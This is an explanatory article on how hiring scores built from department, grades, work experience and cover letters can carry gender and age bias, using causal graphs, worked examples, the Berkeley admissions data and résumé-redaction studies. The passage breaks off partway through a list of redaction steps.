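# Hiring scores built on department, grades and cover letters: how gender and age get in, and what removing them costs

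## How a hiring score can discriminate without seeing gender or age

A hiring score is a number that a model gives to each applicant for a job or a university place, and the employer or university uses it to rank applicants or reject some of them. The model calculates the score from features, which are pieces of information from the application, such as the applicant's degree, marks and earlier jobs. Gender and age are protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which the decision must not discriminate. Leaving them out of the features does less to prevent discrimination than one would expect, because they also influence what the other features contain.

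Employers score applicants partly because there are so many of them. ISE (2026), the British association of student employers, counted 141 applications per graduate role this year. In the United States, SHRM, the association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% of respondents said their organization uses AI in recruiting. Screening and matching résumés is among the most common uses, according to SHRM's April 2026 summary, but the 27% also includes organizations that use AI only to write job advertisements or schedule interviews, so fewer than 27% let AI score applicants. The figure is rough because SHRM did not weight the answers, and it excludes the simplest scores, which involve no AI. A minimum grade is a score with one feature, and 42% of the employers in NACE's *Employer Use of Skills-Based Hiring Practices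 Grows*, a report on American graduate hiring, still screen by grade average, down from 73% in 2019.

### How a score is made

The employer first picks the features. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists those that screening systems typically use: affiliation, education, job experience, IQ score, marital status and address, and often age and gender. The employer then needs an outcome label, the past result the model will be trained to predict. It might be a performance rating, how long an employee stayed, or whether an earlier committee said yes.

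Training joins the two. In the plainest kind of model the score is a weighted sum,

score = w₀ + w₁ × department + w₂ × mark + w₃ × experience + w₄ × letter,

and training means choosing the weights that bring the scores of past applicants as close as possible to their outcome labels, for instance by minimizing the sum of the squared differences. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with something more flexible but pursues the same goal. Finally the employer sets a cut-off. Applicants below it often never reach a human reader: Makhlouf and colleagues note that colleges mostly use such systems as a first filter, to clear away the evident rejections before people decide on the rest.

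This procedure doesn't check whether the outcome label was fair. St George's Hospital Medical School built a screening system from the records of its earlier manual screening, in which staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, the system came to associate race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance, and continued to do so after non-native applicants' English had improved. Performance ratings can also be unfair labels. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), reports that stereotypes about competence can bias supervisors' ratings against women and Black employees. It also describes a feedback loop in which an employer trains its next model on the ratings and lengths of service of the people it hired.

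### Alice's graph

Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) give a toy example in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*. The head of a computer science department wants a model to help select PhD candidates. Each résumé provides six variables: age, gender, the department of the candidate's master's degree, the final mark, years of job experience in computer science, and the quality of the cover letter. The head asks two professors, Alice and Bob, to specify which variables influence which others.

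Alice's drawing is a causal graph, whose arrows run from cause to effect. An arrow from department to mark means that a candidate's mark could have been different at another department. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable also has its own background factor, usually left off the drawing, which stands for everything else that affects it, such as talent, luck or a good teacher.

| Variable | Arrows into it come from | Descendant of | Feeds Alice's score |
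|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | nothing | – | no |
| Age | nothing | – | no |
| Master's department | gender | gender | yes |
| Final mark | department | gender | yes |
| Job experience | gender, age | gender and age | yes |
| Cover-letter quality | nothing | neither | yes |

Alice draws an arrow from gender to department because she has skimmed a well-known study of sex bias in graduate admissions at Berkeley, by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, and concludes that gender affects the choice of department. She draws one from gender to job experience because she has read reports on the gender gap in the computer industry. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. By drawing no arrow directly from gender to mark, she assumes that a candidate in a given department would have got the same marks with the other gender. She also draws no arrow into the letter, so she assumes that neither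 gender nor age affects how well a candidate writes one.

A descendant of a protected attribute is any variable that the attribute influences, directly or through other variables. The mark is a descendant of gender, even though no arrow joins them, because gender influences the department, which influences the mark. The university in the paper treats only gender as protected. For an employer that must also avoid age discrimination, age is a second protected attribute in the same graph, and job experience is its only descendant among the features.

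A proxy is a feature that reveals or stands in for a protected attribute, whether or not the attribute causes the feature. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, and that 40% of the women but only 10% of the men come from an information systems department, the rest from computer science. An applicant from information systems then has an 80% chance of being a woman, and one from computer science a 40% chance. The department is a proxy for gender and also a descendant of it, meaning that gender affects it. A date of birth reveals age exactly, but age does not cause it, so it is a proxy and not a descendant. A final mark can be a descendant of gender but a weak proxy, since gender may lower one group's average by a few points even if the mark reveals very little about any one candidate's gender.

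### Why it is not enough to leave gender and age out

Alice's score uses neither gender nor age. Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs and changing nothing else is called unawareness. Suppose her score is the candidate's final mark, plus 3 points for each year of experience, 5 points for a computer science degree, and twice the cover letter's quality on a scale of ten. The cut-off is 95. Suppose also that four candidates apply: Anna, Adam, Berta and Bruno. Anna and Adam have the same background factors, meaning talent, interests and luck. Berta and Bruno also have the same background factors as each other.

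| Candidate | Age | Department | Mark | Experience (years) | Letter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 27 | information systems | 70 | 2 | 8 | 92 |
| Adam | 27 | computer science | 74 | 3 | 8 | 104 |
| Berta | 24 | computer science | 73 | 0 | 7 | 92 |
| Bruno | 24 | computer science | 73 | 1 | 7 | 95 |

Both men pass and both women fail. Anna's 12 missing points follow Alice's arrows: 5 for the department, 4 for the mark that goes with it, and 3 for the year of work she did not get. Berta chose the same department as Bruno and loses only the 3 points for experience, but still fails. Age also plays a part, because at 27, with Anna's two years of experience, Berta would have scored 98 and passed.

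The model learns its weights from the outcome label, so bias in past decisions can end up in the weight for a department. Suppose that past committees took 5 points off every woman, and that the department has no bearing on merit. A model trained without the gender column cannot reproduce the deduction directly, but it can pick up the difference between departments. With the shares given above, the average deduction was 4 points in information systems (80% of 5) and 2 points in computer science (40% of 5). The model therefore gives information systems a weight of minus 2 relative to computer science, and men from that department also lose 2 points.

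Unawareness does help in this example, reducing the average gap between men and women from 5 points to 0.6. The remaining gap arises because the share of women who carry the 2-point penalty is 30 percentage points higher than the share of men. Its size depends on how well the remaining features reveal gender, and a résumé with many features reveals more than a department does. Fabris and colleagues point out that résumés and video interviews contain many such clues, from names to the timbre of a voice. If no feature or combination of features carried any information about gender, the committees' deduction would be noise to the model and could not create a gap between the groups.

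Leaving a protected attribute out of a model can also make discrimination worse. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that predicts accidents from whether a customer drives a red car. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or prone to accidents than other people. In a linear version, suppose the preference for red equals a × race + b × aggression, and the accident rate equals c × aggression. If the model uses only the car's color, it overestimates the group's accident risk, and the insurer charges its members too much. If the model also uses race, it can subtract a × race and divide by b to recover aggression, the trait the insurer wanted to price.

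The same can happen with grades. If most men choose a department that grades generously, and generous grading is unrelated to later research, a model that includes neither gender nor department will score men too high on average. Including either one could correct this. Whether an employer may lawfully use gender in a score is a separate question.

### What a counterfactual is

The comparison of Anna with Adam worked because the example gave them the same background factors, but nobody can look these up for real applicants. A counterfactual is an estimate of what an applicant's features or score would have been with a different gender or age and the same background factors. Kusner and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, compute it in three steps.

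Suppose the average mark is 72 in group 1 and 68 in group 0, and each applicant's mark is their group's average plus a background factor. An applicant from group 1 has a mark of 75.

1. Infer the background factor from what is known about the applicant: 75 − 72 = 3.
2. Change the attribute, from group 1 to group 0, and leave the background factor alone.
3. Recompute everything downstream of the attribute: 68 + 3 = 71.

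The counterfactual mark of 71 depends on the assumption that a person stays the same number of points above the group average. Suppose instead that marks spread more widely in group 1, with a standard deviation of 6 against 4 in group 0, and that a person keeps the same relative position in the group. Then 75 is half a standard deviation above the average, and the counterfactual mark is 68 + 2 = 70. The result differs because the equation linking group to mark has changed, although the averages and the applicant are the same. In richer models the data do not determine a single value for the background factor, so the first step gives a range of values with probabilities attached.

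In Alice's graph, gender affects the mark only through the department, so an applicant who would have chosen the same department regardless of gender keeps the 75. The shift of 4 points is a further simplification because it averages over applicants who would have switched departments and those who would not.

For a whole score, the third step follows every arrow. If Anna had been a man, her department, mark and experience would have been the same as Adam's, her letter would not have changed, and her score would have been 104. Kusner and colleagues call a score counterfactually fair if this recalculation leaves it unchanged. Alice's score changes, so it is not counterfactually fair.

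In field experiments on hiring, researchers send employers identical résumés under a man's and a woman's name. Only the name differs, so the test detects employers who react to gender itself. A score that uses neither gender nor name as an input always passes. The counterfactual test instead lets features such as department and grades change with gender, so it also detects how gender affected them before the application was written.

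This kind of calculation suits gender better than age. Nothing on a résumé influences a candidate's gender, so Alice draws no arrow into it. Since gender and mark then have no common cause, she can treat the difference between the group averages as gender's influence on the mark. She still needs some care, because the averages cover only people who applied. If women tend to apply only when their marks are high, the averages will understate the difference.

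Alice draws no arrow into age either, but age changes every year, and at any given date it is tied to the year of birth. A candidate who is 25 today could be 40 today only if born 15 years earlier. That person would have had more time to work, which is the one effect that the arrow from age to job experience represents. He or she would also have gone to university at a different time, with other departments to choose from and perhaps other grading habits, so on this reading Alice's graph may be missing arrows from age to department and to mark. Records from a single year cannot separate the effect of being older from that of being born earlier. Records pooled over ten years help, because the employer can compare people of the same age who were born up to a decade apart.

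When the graph includes year of birth, that variable is a cause of age, not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the mother's race is a cause of the applicant's, and argue that any cause of a protected attribute should normally be protected too. By that rule, year of birth is protected along with age, and year of graduation, which depends on year of birth, is a descendant of a protected attribute.

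## Check whether department, grades and work experience carry gender or age

Alice based the arrows in her graph on what she had read about Berkeley and the computer industry. An employer that builds a score on such a graph needs a stronger basis. It has to find out whether gender or age influences each feature, which takes evidence about causes. It also has to find out how well each feature predicts gender or age, which it can measure on its own applicants.

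### Department

Alice's arrow from gender to department goes back to the fall of 1973, when the University of California, Berkeley, considered 12,763 applicants for graduate study in 101 departments. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined these figures for sex bias in a 1975 article in *Science*. Because each department decided on its own applicants, they compared men with women within each department, and the difference largely disappeared.

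| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. As a result, about 45% of men and 30% of women were admitted across all six departments, although women had the higher admission rate in four of them. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* adjusts for department choice by giving both sexes the same spread of applications, which results in admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

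A hiring score that gives points for particular degrees favors whichever sex is more common in those degrees, even if every department treats men and women alike. Berkeley's overall admissions figures showed a similar effect.

Why the women applied where they did is harder to settle. Bickel and his colleagues did not blame the admissions committees, but they did not think women had chosen freely. They argued that socialization and education had "shunted" women toward fields that were more crowded and less well funded. Berkeley itself may have played a part. The UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Committee on Senate Policy* quotes a 1969 message in which the committee remarked that only 15 women were full professors there. Someone who takes the applications as free choices will treat department as a permitted path, meaning a route of influence that the decision maker accepts as legitimate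 and so does not correct.

Chiappa and Isaac (2019) argue in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* that the answer can also depend on whose responsibility is in question. A college that rejects more women because more of them apply to competitive departments may have acted fairly, even though society was unfair in discouraging them from applying elsewhere. If the college lowers the admission rates of departments because women prefer them, the college is being unfair.

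If a different gender would have changed an applicant's chance of choosing engineering, department is a descendant of gender in the causal graph, whether the cause was a preference or a discouraging teacher. People who disagree about free choice and steering therefore disagree about what to do with the feature, not about the graph.

The committees' impartiality is also less certain than the table suggests. The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, could affect both which department they chose and whether they were admitted. If only exceptionally strong women applied to department A, a fair committee would have admitted women at a much higher rate than men, and the actual gap, 82% for women against 62% for men, might be too small.

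In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) allowed for such hidden factors and tested what the data could still rule out. If the committees ignored sex, a given person would get the same decision from a department as a man or as a woman. So the share of all female applicants who applied to a department and got in, plus the share of all male applicants who applied there and were rejected, cannot exceed 100%, because nobody would be admitted there as a woman but rejected as a man. The same holds with the sexes swapped. All six departments pass this test easily, and Bhadane and colleagues call the fairness of the committees "undecidable".

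These departments would have passed the test whatever their committees decided. For each department, neither sum can exceed the share of all female applicants who applied there plus the share of all male applicants who did, and the highest total is 44%, in department C. Kruskal's objection also applies to an employer that compares scores within each department and finds no gap.

Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, studied another university and found that when one sex had an advantage in admission to a program, it was the one with fewer applicants. All six Berkeley departments in the table fit that pattern, although the gap in admission rates is 5 percentage points or less in every department except A. Committees may have favored the sex with fewer applicants, or those applicants may have been stronger candidates. Admission rates alone are not enough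 to tell these explanations apart.

The proportion of women still varies widely by field. Women were 58.6% of all master's students in the European Union in 2022, but 26.2% of those in information and communication technologies (ICT) and 75.6% of those in education, according to EU Reporter's *Women in master's and PhD studies in the EU*. *More and more women are graduating from university in the EU* (Magenta, 2026) reports that men outnumbered women by 3.7 to 1 among 2024 ICT graduates at all levels. The proportion also varies between narrower categories, including the two in the toy case. In the Computing Research Association's (CRA) 2025 survey of North American departments, women are 24.0% of new doctoral students in computer science but 45.7% of those in information programs, counting only students whose gender is known.

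These shares change slowly. In California, women earned nearly 16% of computer science bachelor's degrees in 2009–10 and about 23% in 2022–23, after efforts to attract women to science and engineering had cost millions of dollars (CalMatters, 2025). Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the gap, since many young women have strong skills in mathematics and science, according to the European Parliament briefing *Women in STEM in the EU* (Zamfir, 2026). An OECD working paper, *A Bird's Eye View of Gender Differences in Education in OECD Countries*, links field choice to attitudes and self-perceptions influenced by social norms. This partly supports the steering account, but a preference that norms helped to form is still a preference, and nobody knows how much of the gap would remain without those norms.

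Department is less strongly linked to age than to gender. Few people over 45 have a master's degree in data science, for example, because few universities offered one when they were students. The share of men among computer science graduates has also changed, so a computer science degree from 2010 is slightly more likely to belong to a man than one from 2023.

### Grades

Departments differ in how strictly they mark. *Where A Is Ordinary* (Rojstaczer and Healy, 2012) found that American colleges focused on science and engineering graded more strictly than those focused on the liberal arts. A single minimum grade would therefore tend to disadvantage men, who are more common in the strict fields. In the toy case it disadvantages women. If information systems marks 4 points lower than computer science, and 40% of the women but 10% of the men studied it, the women's average mark falls 1.2 points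 behind the men's even if every marker treats men and women the same.

An employer can remove differences in grading strictness between departments by replacing each applicant's grade with their rank within the department. This assumes that students in different departments are equally good on average. If a stricter department has stronger students, the correction is unfair to them.

Individual markers may also treat men and women differently. Bradley (1984), in *Sex Bias in the Evaluation of Students*, reported that many studies of the day had found a bias toward men, while some had found no bias and some a bias toward women. She cites a review by Nieva and Gutek, who tried to explain the disagreement by suggesting that bias tends to appear when the criteria are ambiguous and when the task does not fit the evaluator's idea of what men or women do. If so, a multiple-choice exam leaves less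 room for bias than a supervised thesis. A university can check for this by comparing anonymously marked exams with work that carries the student's name. If women do worse relative to men on the named work than on the exams, the cause could be bias, or it could be that exams and theses test different skills.

Employers may then read the same grade differently for men and women. For *The Mark of a Woman's Record* (2018), Natasha Quadlin sent out 2,106 job applications, varying the applicant's grades, gender and college major. Employers called back high-achieving men nearly twice as often as high-achieving women, and three times as often among mathematics majors. Grades made little difference for men, while women did best with moderate grades. Quadlin also surveyed 261 people who make hiring decisions. They looked for competence and commitment in men and likeability in women, and were more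 skeptical of women with top grades.

Not all earlier experiments match hers. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), 127 science professors rated the same application for a laboratory job, randomly given a man's or a woman's name, and they favored the man. In *Yet More Academic Hiring*, Orzel describes a 2015 experiment on faculty posts in which professors preferred the woman by about two to one. Those professors were choosing among plainly excellent candidates, whereas the laboratory applicant had a mixed record. Nieva and Gutek's point about ambiguity would account for some of the difference, though the jobs also differed.

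An employer's reaction to a mark gets into the score through the outcome label. It adds no arrow from gender to mark in Alice's graph, because it does not change the mark. Suppose the label is a past callback and callbacks follow Quadlin's pattern. A model that doesn't use gender averages over men and women, and gives high marks too little credit for everybody. If the model is flexible and other features reveal gender, it can learn to discount high marks only for applicants who resemble the women in the records.

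Age affects marks through the year of graduation. In England, about 16% of graduates received a first, the highest class of degree, in 2010–11 and about 38% in 2020–21, according to the Office for Students, the regulator of English universities. The share has fallen since. An employer that accepts only firsts would exclude a larger share of the earlier graduates, most of whom are ten years older. Some of the rise may reflect better teaching or preparation. Whatever the cause, the graph for any employer whose applicants graduated years apart should include the arrow from age to mark that Alice left out.

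Ranking applicants within their graduating year removes the drift. The year reveals age, so the employer should compute the ranks first and pass only those to the model.

### Work experience

Years of work experience are closely tied to age. An applicant with twelve years of work is very unlikely to be under 30, and a résumé that dates the first job and the degree shows the applicant's age to within a few years. Deleting the date of birth therefore removes very little information about age if the model still receives those dates.

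Gender affects work experience in several ways. Fabris and colleagues note that employers treat earlier experience as a basic sign of suitability, but men and women work in different sectors. Most of the field experiments they survey found discrimination against women in jobs that men dominate, and against men in jobs that women dominate. A woman rejected for a first programming job because of her gender has less experience when she applies for the next one. According to The Brussels Times' *ICT education sees EU progress in quantity but declines in equality*, women were 16.6% of employed people in the EU with an ICT education in 2025, down from 17.9% the year before. Women make up a larger share of recent ICT graduates, about 21%, probably in part because they were rarer among older graduates. Women leaving work may also explain some of the difference.

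Differences in experience can reflect real differences in skill. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cody Cook, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Men stayed on the platform longer and drove more hours a week, so they gained far more experience. Men and women improved equally over the same number of trips. Experience therefore depends partly on gender but is also a fair measure of what a driver has learned, so removing it makes a score less accurate.

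In *Children and Gender Inequality*, Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Jakob Søgaard found that Danish women's earnings end up about 20% behind men's after the first child, in roughly equal parts because of leaving work, shorter hours and lower wage rates. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) gives the example of a promotion algorithm that ignores sex but marks down parental leave, which one sex takes more often.

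Work experience carries more gender if the employer counts the months a person has worked, and more age if it counts the years since their degree. A woman who graduated ten years ago and spent two of those years at home with a child has eight years of experience by the first count. At 3 points a year in Alice's score, she loses 6 points for the break. By the second count she has ten years and loses nothing, but that figure is little more than a measure of her age.

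Unlike the other features, experience usually helps older applicants. Suppose David, aged 41, joins the candidates in the toy case. He has a computer science degree, a mark of 68 from a time when departments gave lower marks, ten years of experience and a letter worth 7. He scores 117 and Bruno scores 95, but without the points for experience David scores 87 and Bruno 92. Removing experience because it reveals age therefore puts David behind the younger Bruno, while the mark that counts against David stays in the score.

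Deleting work experience hurts older applicants only if the model gives experience a positive weight. Field experiments point to discrimination against older applicants, according to Fabris and colleagues, so a model trained on past hiring decisions may have learned to lower scores after fifteen or twenty years of experience. Deletion would then help older applicants. The employer should check how the score changes across the whole range of experience before deciding. Courts have had to consider separately whether rewarding experience discriminates by age.

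### Predict gender and age from each feature

An employer with past applications can measure how much each feature reveals about gender and age. To do this, it needs the applicants' gender and date of birth, which it should collect separately and keep out of the scoring model.

1. Choose one feature, for example department, and train a model to predict gender from it, using part of the applications.
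2. Test the model on the applications it has not seen.
3. Compare the result with what guessing achieves.
4. Do the same for age, then repeat both with all the features together, because a combination can reveal more than any single feature.

In the Berkeley table, for example, guessing the more common sex in each department is correct for 3,161 of the 4,526 applicants, or 70%. Guessing "man" every time is correct for 59%, so knowing the department adds about 10 points of accuracy.

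Accuracy can mislead when one group is small. In the toy case, with equal numbers of men and women, department predicts gender correctly for 65% of applicants, against 50% by guessing. If women are only 24% of the pool, as in CRA's figures for new doctoral students in computer science, department is right for 78%, but guessing "man" every time is already right for 76%. Accuracy then makes department look almost uninformative, although men and women choose departments just as before.

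A better measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the feature does no better than chance at telling women from men, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. For the toy department the AUC is 0.65 in both pools, and for the Berkeley departments it is 0.77. In a pool as small as 50 women and 150 men, an uninformative feature can easily have an AUC anywhere from 0.41 to 0.59 by chance.

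Age is a number, so the natural measure is how far off the predictions are. If guessing the average age for every applicant is typically off by 6 years, and predicting age from work experience is typically off by 2, then experience reveals most of the variation in age.

A feature with a low AUC can still put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose that men's marks average 70 and women's 68, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The AUC is about 0.56, so the mark barely predicts an applicant's gender. But if the employer accepts only marks of 80 or more, 15.9% of the men and 11.5% of the women pass, which is over a quarter less often for women. The AUC measures only how well a feature predicts gender, so group averages and pass rates have to be compared as well.

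A high AUC does not prove that the feature is a descendant, either. Records often contain only people who passed an earlier filter, and a filter can link a feature to gender even if gender does not influence that feature. Suppose an employer kept only applicants whose mark plus 3 points per year of experience was at least 75. A man with one year of experience needed a mark of 72, and a woman who had missed that year needed 75. The women on file therefore have higher marks on average, and a model can use marks to predict gender even if gender has no influence on marks. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as passing this filter, a collider. Chiappa and Isaac explain how looking only at cases with one value of a collider can link causes that are otherwise separate.

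Hidden variables cause the same problem with age. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) includes a hiring graph in which a hidden variable related to age influences an applicant's qualifications. Year of birth could be such a variable in an employer's records, so a model might predict age well from the type of degree even if growing older doesn't affect which type a person has.

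A missing association does not prove that there is no influence either. Suppose markers take 2 points off women's work, and 75% of women but 25% of men choose a department that adds 4 points to everyone's mark. The choice of department puts women 2 points ahead on average, and the markers cancel that lead, so men and women have the same average mark. Gender influences the mark in both ways, but the check shows almost no association.

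Fagan suggests a different use of the protected attribute: testing whether a feature predicts the outcome only because it stands in for that attribute. In his toy case, a bank predicts loan defaults from a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts, and each explains half of the variation. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the share each explains drops to zero. The employer can run the same comparison by training its score with and without gender, for analysis only. In the earlier example of committees that took 5 points off every woman, adding gender would move the weight on information systems from minus 2 to zero. If a weight stays nonzero, the feature predicts something that gender does not, but gender may still affect the feature, and the outcome label may still be unfair.

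To decide whether gender or age affects a feature such as grades, an employer needs a case in which gender or age varies and little else does, or one in which somebody changed how gender or age could affect the feature. For example, if women's marks rise relative to men's in the year a university introduces anonymous marking, and nothing else about its exams or students changes, then gender had been influencing how markers graded.

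## Check whether cover letters carry gender or age

In Alice's graph, gender influences the department, the mark and the work experience, but no arrow leads into cover-letter quality. A university that refuses to score candidates on anything gender influences would have only the letter left, so its approach would depend on gender having no influence on the letter.

The letter enters Alice's score as a rating out of ten. The grader may be a professor, a recruiter or a language model. Gender and age can affect both how the candidate writes the letter and how the grader rates it. A letter can also reveal gender without that affecting its quality. If a candidate mentions the women's rowing team and the grader ignores it, the rating stays the same. The text is then a proxy for gender, but its quality is not a descendant of gender. If an employer skips the rating and feeds the whole text to a model,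 every clue in the text becomes an input to the score, including those a grader would have ignored.

### How a letter gives away gender or age

Some applicants reveal their gender or age by mentioning a maternity leave or thirty years in the trade. In German, many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, so an applicant who names her last job often reveals her gender.

The clubs, colleges and employers that an applicant names can reveal gender almost as clearly. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained a model to guess gender from the résumés of applicants to eight American IT firms. The words that helped it most included "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant" for men, and "ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley", a women's college, for women.

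Style also differs by gender, which can change how good a letter seems. In the same list, "competed" and "founded" pointed to men, and "organized" and "volunteered" to women. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of the LinkedIn profiles of recent MBA graduates in which women described their accomplishments more modestly than men. A grader who rewards confident claims would rate such women lower without guessing their gender, so Alice would need an arrow from gender to letter quality.

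Words that have gone out of use can reveal an applicant's age. A British applicant who mentions O-levels probably took them before GCSEs replaced them in 1988, and one who studied at a polytechnic probably did so before the polytechnics became universities in 1992. The names of discontinued software can also suggest age. These clues are hard to separate from experience, since an engineer who lists the old systems she maintained is describing her skills as well as revealing her generation.

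### What the grader adds

Fabris and colleagues report that people associate leadership and ambition with men and warmth with women, and that they often penalize women who seem more self-confident and less warm than expected. A sentence about leading a team could therefore raise a letter's rating if it has a man's name on it and lower the rating of the same letter if it has a woman's.

A one-point difference in a letter's rating can decide whether an applicant passes. Bruno passed Alice's cut-off with exactly 95. If a grader had seen a woman's name on his letter and rated it 6 instead of 7, he would have scored 93 and failed.

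Language models have their own biases as graders. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave several older models identical résumés under different names. On the whole, the models were more likely to hire candidates with women's names but recommended lower pay for them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models often choose between two equally qualified candidates when they should call a tie.

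Hiding the name stops a grader from reacting to the name, but the clues in the text remain.

### Amazon's résumé model and the biographies study

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building a model to rate job applicants from one to five stars based on their résumés, according to Dastin's Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon trained the model on résumés from a ten-year period, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 the company knew that the model did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Goodman reports in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that the model marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain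 women's colleges.

Amazon edited the model to treat such terms as neutral. By early 2017 it had abandoned the tool because it could not guarantee that the model wouldn't learn other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Bias may not have been the only reason, since the model was also returning results almost at random, according to the version of the Reuters article that Arab News (2018) ran. The story is based on what people close to the project told a reporter, and it does not show how much bias remained after the edit.

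De-Arteaga and colleagues measured what remains after this kind of edit. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained models to predict each person's occupation, as recruiting software might when it searches for candidates. They trained the models once on the full text and once on text without first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mr". With the full text, the simplest model recognized 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those the model recognized, so a recruiter who relied on it would have found a smaller share of women than the biographies contained.

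Deleting the gendered words narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But some occupations kept large gaps, and the models still tended to do better on the gender more common in an occupation. For the simplest model, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained models to guess gender from the edited biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation so that the models could not infer gender from occupation. The simplest model was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance. The neural network that predicted occupations also gave the word "women" more weight after the deletions than before, so it had partly replaced "she" with another clue to gender. Some of the remaining clues may be relevant to the job, since men and women may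 specialize in different things within an occupation.

### What current models recover

Recent language models guess gender far more accurately when the clues are strong. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, without names, and added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They based the entries on stereotypes, such as men building custom PCs and women baking pastries. They scored the guesses with F1, which is 1 for perfect guesses and about 0.5 for random ones. Eighteen models scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on gender, and human volunteers scored 0.96. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 0.47 without the added section. Activities raised its score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

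Those figures are close to an upper limit, because Tan and colleagues chose entries that people would recognize. Gender can be much harder to infer from real documents. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes a test on letters for applicants to a medical residency program. The researchers replaced all names and pronouns with female ones, but models still guessed the applicant's gender correctly 63% of the time, and 60% after the researchers also masked the most telling words. The 63% may overstate how well the models can tell men from women, since their macro F1 score, which gives both groups equal weight, was only 57%.

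A model that can recover an attribute may not use it in scoring. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested ethnic background instead of gender. Its nine models identified ethnic background about 76% of the time from descriptions of community work, activities and interests. When the models scored the same résumés for a job, the difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. But in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, résumés with male entries ranked above those with female entries in all four ethnic groups when models scored them one at a time. A high recovery rate is therefore a reason to test whether the finished score discriminates, but it doesn't prove that it does.

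These experiments varied gender or ethnicity, but not age. An employer can check its letters for age the same way it checks its other features.

### Redaction, step by step

Redaction means deleting whatever reveals a protected attribute before the grader or scoring model sees the text. Parasurama and Sedoc paired 174,000 résumés from men with 174,000 from women who had similar experience, degrees and skills, so that a model could not simply guess gender from occupation. They then redacted the résumés step by step and used the AUC to measure how well a model could still guess gender after each deletion.

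| Deleted so far | Model guessing gender | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses, links | word counts | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "salesman" and "waitress" | word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most telling words | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most telling words | BigBird | 0.72 |
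| Also the 20,000 most telling words | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling words | BigBird | 0.54 |

Deleting hobbies made almost no difference, probably because real applicants rarely list hobbies as stereotyped as those in the Singapore résumés. Changing the model mattered more. On the same text, the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.82 with BigBird, a neural language model that uses context and can pick up style that word counts miss. An employer that tests its redaction only with a simple model will overestimate how well it works.

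Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants got a callback. Its accuracy held up as they deleted roughly 10,000 words, which lowered the AUC for gender to about 0.7. Deleting more words made the predictions worse.

The true trade-off may differ from the measured one. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after each deletion, and a retrained model might find clues in the redacted text that the original had not needed. Accuracy here also means agreement with past callbacks, so if recruiters had favored men, part of the accuracy lost through redaction came from copying that preference.

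For cover letters, the procedure could look like this:

1. Delete names, addresses, links and signatures before any person or model grades the letter.
2. Put gendered words and job titles into one neutral form, and delete dates, lengths of career and the names of old qualifications.
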